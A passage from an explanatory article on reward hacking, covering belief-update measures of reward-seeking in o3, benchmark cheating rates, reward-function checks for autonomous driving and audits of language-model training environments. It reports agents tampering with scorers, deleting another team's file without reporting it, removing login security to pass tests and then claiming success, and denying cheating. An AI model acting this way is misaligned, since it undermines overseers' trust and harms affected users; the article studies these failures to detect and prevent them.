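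The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy of the model learned that graders reward one style of code and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. Both copies read about both styles, so a model that simply copied any style it had read about would show no consistent preference for the grader.

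They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow over the run, while gaps between the other authorities stayed small. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had a far larger effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one. A similar test about falsifying regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

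*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* checked its measure on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Since 33 points is well above zero, a moderate gap does not show that a model cheats. The method also depends on the model believing the documents. A commenter on the paper expected the method to work less well on more capable models, which might notice that the documents are false.

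*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3 but found no growth in reward-seeking. Olmo 3's developers have published versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides whether an answer is correct. The study was a project for a training course and tested a single model, so it does little to undermine the finding about o3, but it does count against the view that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, and neither experiment shows which difference mattered.

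### Cheating in the newest models

In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than others on complex tasks. The figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 safety benchmarks that the AI security company Gray Swan launched that month. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tracker's reward-hacking benchmark, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent is counted as reward hacking if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

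OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Models from these two companies had the seven lowest rates. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Five months earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The later rate of 0.8% is not evidence of progress, because the two tests used different tasks and definitions of cheating. Cybersecurity tasks may also offer more opportunities to cheat than ordinary office or coding work.

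The differences between models in Gray Swan's results are more informative, because all the models took the same test. Developers of advanced models generally rely on reinforcement learning, yet the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. The AI Security Institute likewise attributed cheating largely to training techniques, including alignment training, and not to capability alone. Training by reward therefore does not inevitably produce frequent cheating. The low rates are weaker evidence against Baum's argument, because a model that complies only when it expects to be caught would also have a low rate if it recognised the scenarios as tests.

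## Checking a reward function before and after training

A designer can find many faults in a reward function before any agent trains on it by checking whether a good run earns more total reward than a bad one. Knox and colleagues built eight checks around this kind of reasoning and applied them to research on autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied 10 closely, asking the authors for details the papers left out.

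Failing any of the first five checks means the reward function has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour instead of measuring outcomes, with no assurance that the best policy stays good | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward; 8 of these were studied closely, and none gave an assurance |
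| 2. Preference order | A run that people agree is worse has the higher return | 7 of the 9 rewards that allowed the test |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A policy that causes harm more often than people would accept still outscores a safe one | All 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | A trained policy keeps misbehaving in a way that the reward encourages | One mild case, no catastrophic ones |
| 5. Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that matters | All 10 |
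| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward until the agent behaves | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper does not fully state the reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run | 9 of 10 |

### Shaping, missing terms and tuning

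One paper penalised lane changes, which also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A fuel penalty could likewise discourage the burst of speed needed to avoid a crash, but fuel is a real expense, so the penalty can be weighted correctly, and burning fuel to avoid a crash then increases the total reward. Lane changes have no correct weight in this sense, because nobody cares about them for their own sake.

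*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment. The risk arises when the agent can reach high-reward states only occasionally but can often visit valuable states that give little reward themselves. A warehouse may fit this description, since the robot delivers a parcel only occasionally but can stay near the packing station at any time.

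In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends first writing the reward without shaping, then adding any shaping as a separate function and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the unshaped return falls, the shaping is probably the cause. None of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated it from the rest of the reward, and only three reported returns. Readers of the others could not easily tell whether frequent collisions came from the reward or from poor training.

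The finding that all 10 rewards lacked an attribute is more subjective, because Knox and colleagues judged them against their own list of what matters in driving. A reward can also include a term that measures the wrong thing. If a car earns reward in proportion to the distance covered, one that always stops halfway scores the same on progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. Redundant terms make the total weight on an outcome hard to judge, as when a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car.

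Trial-and-error tuning adapts the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. Booth and colleagues, too, found that this kind of tuning is the norm among practitioners. Knox and colleagues accept it in two cases: when the designer is tuning a separate shaping function, and when the agent's behaviour shows that the designer had misunderstood the task.

### A crash compared with a parked car

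For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 for leaving the lane completely and at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes at 60 km/h therefore earns

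500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002 ≈ 501

The parked car earns 0. The crash scored higher than the parked car under seven of the nine reward functions. The tenth reward function came from a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible.

The remaining two rewards ranked the crash below parking, so the next question is how many crashes they would tolerate. Let p be the share of successful drives at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

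G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

G is the return of a run. Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

At this indifference point, there are p / (1 − p) successful drives for every crash. The crash happens halfway, so

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

For the more cautious of the two rewards, the returns were about −516 for the crash, −120 for parking and −31 for success. That makes p about 0.96, or 25 successful drives per crash. The routes were only about 40 metres long, so a car could crash once per kilometre and still score as well as a parked one. Under the other reward, it could crash every 110 metres and do the same.

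Knox and colleagues compared these figures with US accident rates. By their estimate, a car that crashed once per kilometre would crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The human figures are rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, but neither problem could explain a gap this large.

The result depends on how a run ends. The parked car scored −120 because it lost 1 point per second until a two-minute time limit. With a four-minute limit it would score −240, and the same reward would tolerate a crash every 73 metres. A paper that omits the time limit therefore leaves out information needed to calculate how often its reward tolerates a crash.

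A heavy collision penalty can teach an unskilled agent to stay parked, so designers might defend lenient penalties as an aid to learning. Knox and colleagues reply that a good starting policy or careful shaping can prevent this behavior. They add that the right weight for learning depends on how well the agent currently drives, whereas the true reward defines the task and should not change with the agent's skill. They suggest raising the collision weight gradually, as with the clumsy warehouse robot, but leave a demonstration to future work.

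### Applying the checks to the warehouse robot

Suppose the designer of the warehouse robot sets the collision penalty to 500. The reward passes the second check, because a shortcut trip with a collision scores 8 − 500 = −492, while parking for a minute scores −6. It fails the third. Dividing the shortcut's gain by the penalty gives the collision risk at which the two routes score the same:

4 / 500 = 0.008

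The shortcut therefore raises the return as long as it causes fewer than one collision per 125 trips. The owner's limit is one per 10,000 deliveries, which is 80 times stricter. The shortcut actually causes one collision per 1,000 trips, so it gains an average of 3.5 points per trip while causing ten times as many collisions as the owner allows.

The designer corrects the penalty by dividing the gain by the permitted risk, which gives 4 / 0.0001 = 40,000. A penalty just above the break-even value of 4,000 would keep the robot out of the aisle today. But if mirrors cut the risk to one in 5,000, the robot would start using the shortcut again, even though the risk would still be twice the limit. A penalty of 40,000 would keep it out in both cases.

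The answer also depends on which safe alternative is available. If a pallet blocks the long route, the robot must choose between the shortcut and parking, which differ by 14 points.

| Situation | Gain from the shortcut | Collision rate tolerated at a penalty of 500 | Penalty that matches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parcel, long route open | 4 | 1 in 125 | 40,000 |
| Urgent parcel, long route open | 12 | 1 in 42 | 120,000 |
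| Ordinary parcel, long route blocked | 14 | 1 in 36 | 140,000 |

A designer who wants a single penalty needs the largest figure in the last column. The designer would not have to recalculate the penalty whenever the tasks change if there were a separate collision budget.

The learning algorithm must also receive the same reward values that the formula produces. Knox's slides warn about clipping. If an algorithm clips rewards to the range −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 becomes the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

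### Scoring how well a reward matches people's preferences

A designer can extend the second check from one pair of runs to many. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient, which runs from −1 (the reward reverses every human preference) to 1 (it matches them all). If there are no ties, the score is

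(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / total pairs

Suppose a successful drive scores 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash then scores 4 on average, more than parking, although people would rather park. The reward ranks the other five pairs of these four options as people do, so its agreement score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The score doesn't show that the one mismatch is about how much risk to take, so a designer should read the list of mismatches too. Here, a crash penalty above 90 would remove the mismatch.

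The score requires no trained agent and no known true reward. In a study of 11 practitioners, those using it picked reward functions that trained good policies 41% more often. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioners had seen the score, and 20% if they had not. The two groups made 44 and 50 adjustments on average. The samples are very small, and neither task had a separate safety rule.

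### Testing the trained policy

After training, the designer should count the robot's violations using a measure other than the reward. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behaviour, points out that developers often use one success test for the training reward, the training data filter and the final benchmark. An error in that test then goes unnoticed at every stage. In the warehouse, an overhead camera that isn't used to compute the reward could record the collisions that the bumper misses.

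A separate count can also show differences that don't appear in the return. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, note that two models with similar rewards can behave quite differently. They studied an internet traffic controller that sometimes lowered its sending rate when the network was almost perfectly clear. Their method has an expert label such actions as undesirable, trains a small decision tree to recognise similar ones, and lets the expert inspect the tree for a cause. The agent is then retrained with a lower reward for actions the tree flags. Undesirable behaviour became much rarer in all three of their case studies, with a slight loss of performance in one. However, the method lowers the reward by multiplying it by a factor, so it can remove an action's positive reward but can't turn it into a penalty, which is too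 weak for a serious hazard.

Next, the designer can compare matched situations that differ only in what the rule permits, as Shen did with strict and generous limits on outside requests. If the robot enters the aisle on 90 of 100 trips with permission and on 90 of 100 otherwise identical trips without permission, it is ignoring the rule. If it never enters in either case, it has learned to avoid the aisle altogether, though it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only forbidden trips. Matched trips with the supervisor's camera on and off would show whether the robot complies only when the camera is on.

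If the robot misbehaves, the designer needs to know whether the reward encouraged it. Knox and colleagues suggest taking the bad run, changing it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and comparing the two returns. Suppose the robot drives into the aisle on a red light and delivers in 20 seconds, for 8 points. In the corrected run it waits 15 seconds for green, delivers in 35 seconds and earns 6.5. The bad run earns 1.5 more, so the reward favours running the light, and longer training will probably make the behaviour more common. If the corrected run scored higher, the designer should look for the fault in the training instead.

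Designers need to repeat these tests whenever the agent becomes more capable. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer after settling on a reward than while tuning it. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour sometimes appeared suddenly as networks grew, so a small or briefly trained agent can pass tests that a larger or longer-trained one would fail.

### Auditing the tasks that train language models

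The reward for a language-model agent often comes from a program that runs tests on the agent's work, so auditors have begun to examine tasks and their tests together. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) look for coding tasks whose tests contradict their written descriptions. In one such task, the description said to keep a protection against hijacked login sessions, but a corrupted test required its removal. The agent therefore deleted the protection, then reported that all the tests passed.

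SpecGuard uses a language model to translate the description and the tests separately into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean then checks whether any program could satisfy both translations. The system detected up to 72.8% of deliberately planted conflicts and proved up to 51.1%, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1% of faulty tasks, compared with 39.8% when the model judged the tasks directly. But it reached no verdict on another 34.9% of faulty tasks, and it raised false alarms on 6.0% of sound tasks, compared with 2.3% for direct judgment. It flagged nine of 22 real conflicts from GitHub. The proofs are reliable only if the translations are faithful, and a manual audit found 52 of 60 faithful. The method also cannot find a hazard that both the description and the tests omit.

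Tests can also be checked by trying to write wrong solutions that pass them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write such solutions, then ran each one to confirm that it behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing wrong solution for 22.4% of 49 tasks. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. Both models were shown part of the correct fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without it, the newer model's figure fell to 32.0%. Some of the solutions counted as wrong may also differ from the correct fix in harmless ways. The tests were the same for both models, so an audit result is hard to interpret without knowing which model wrote the solutions.

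Rajan also examined 873 successful runs that had served as training data for a coding agent. A model reviewer classified 6.9% as wrong fixes that had passed the tests, including one that removed security checks from a login service. But model reviewers were unreliable at assessing repairs. One marked seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but running the new tests confirmed only one repair.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models found exploits in 22% of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, and in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0.

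### Auditing while training runs

*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of language-model agents, describes audits every one to three days across 147 environments. The developers looked for suspicious commands, clusters of runs with exactly the same score, and flaws in the three highest-scoring runs of each environment. They made 305 fixes, and they first found many kinds of fault in the agents' runs rather than in code reviews. In 60 environments, the feedback to the agent leaked part of the answer. In one graphics task, a program that rejected every input earned about 80% of each of the top three scores.

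A designer can catch that last fault before training by scoring trivial policies, such as doing nothing or always giving the same answer. These policies should earn about zero reward. In the warehouse, the obvious one to test is the parked robot.

Closing one loophole often led to cheating by another route. After the developers removed later versions of the code from the project history, 24 of 66 runs in one environment downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. *Avalon-M1* recommends enforcing the underlying requirement rather than blocking each exploit as it appears, for example by generating new test cases for every submission.

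*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a useful consistency test that looks for different grades on identical or very similar work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) combines attacks on environments before training with audits during training, and gives no reward to runs with confirmed cheating. The share of such runs stayed below 2% throughout, but this figure excludes any cheating the grader missed.

Detectors that read a record of the agent's run have similar gaps. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples. The best were right about 93% of the time. But the four strongest models that completed every test were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long runs with tools than on other material, and the share of cheating they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*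 (Shihab, 2025) reports that automated detectors for older kinds of agent caught 81.7% of cases across 15 environments, and that 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 3.5% of honest runs. It flags 180 cheating runs and 343 honest ones, so about two in three alarms are false. Automatically penalizing every flagged run would therefore penalize more honest runs than cheating ones.

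To measure how well they detect cheating, auditors need to know which runs contain it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes building known loopholes into tasks, so that software can record with certainty when an agent uses one. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents took them in 21% to 76% of runs. The lowest rate rises to 47% if we count only the runs in which the agent engaged with the task. An agent can look safe by doing very little, so auditors should report task completion beside every violation rate.

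### What a passed check leaves open

Each check covers only the comparisons someone thought to make. A reward function can rank a collision below parking and still have no term for crowding people or reversing into them. Knox and colleagues point out that nearly all their checks also work on learned reward models, but someone still has to choose the runs to compare.

A sound reward does not guarantee a safe policy. Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting, but most of the papers they examined trained with it, so a reward that passes their check may still favour unsafe behaviour in training. The agent may also never find the best policy. A few hundred test trips without a collision are too few to establish a collision rate of one in 10,000. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, and an audit that finds no loophole may have missed one that a different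 attacker would find.

### From symptom to next test

Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the table pairs each likely fault with a test that could rule it out.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays parked | The penalty is too heavy for its present skill, or applies to movement itself | Compare the return of parking with that of a careful delivery; if delivery scores higher, start with a lower weight and raise it |
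| It takes the shortcut despite a collision penalty | The weight is below break-even, or discounting or clipping shrinks it | Divide the gain by the penalty that reaches the learning algorithm, and compare the result with the permitted risk |
| The return rises and so do violations on a separate sensor | The reward omits the harm, or its own sensor misses it | Recalculate the reward for those runs using the separate sensor's data |
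| It enters the aisle equally often with and without permission | The state or the reward lacks the permission | Check that both receive the supervisor's latest message, then repeat the matched trips |
| It obeys only when the camera is on | It can predict which violations will go unnoticed | Add a hidden sensor and vary the checks at random |
| The shaped return rises while the true return falls | The agent is collecting a shaping bonus | Retrain without the bonus, or with potential-based shaping |
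| It was safe early in training and is unsafe now | It has found a loophole, or forgotten an old lesson | Compare the bad run with a minimally corrected version; if the corrected run scores higher, look for forgetting |
| A do-nothing policy scores well | The scoring gives credit for trivial answers | Score several trivial policies and set the baseline so that they earn about zero |
| Almost identical runs get very different rewards | The grader or a sensor is unreliable | Grade the same run several times |
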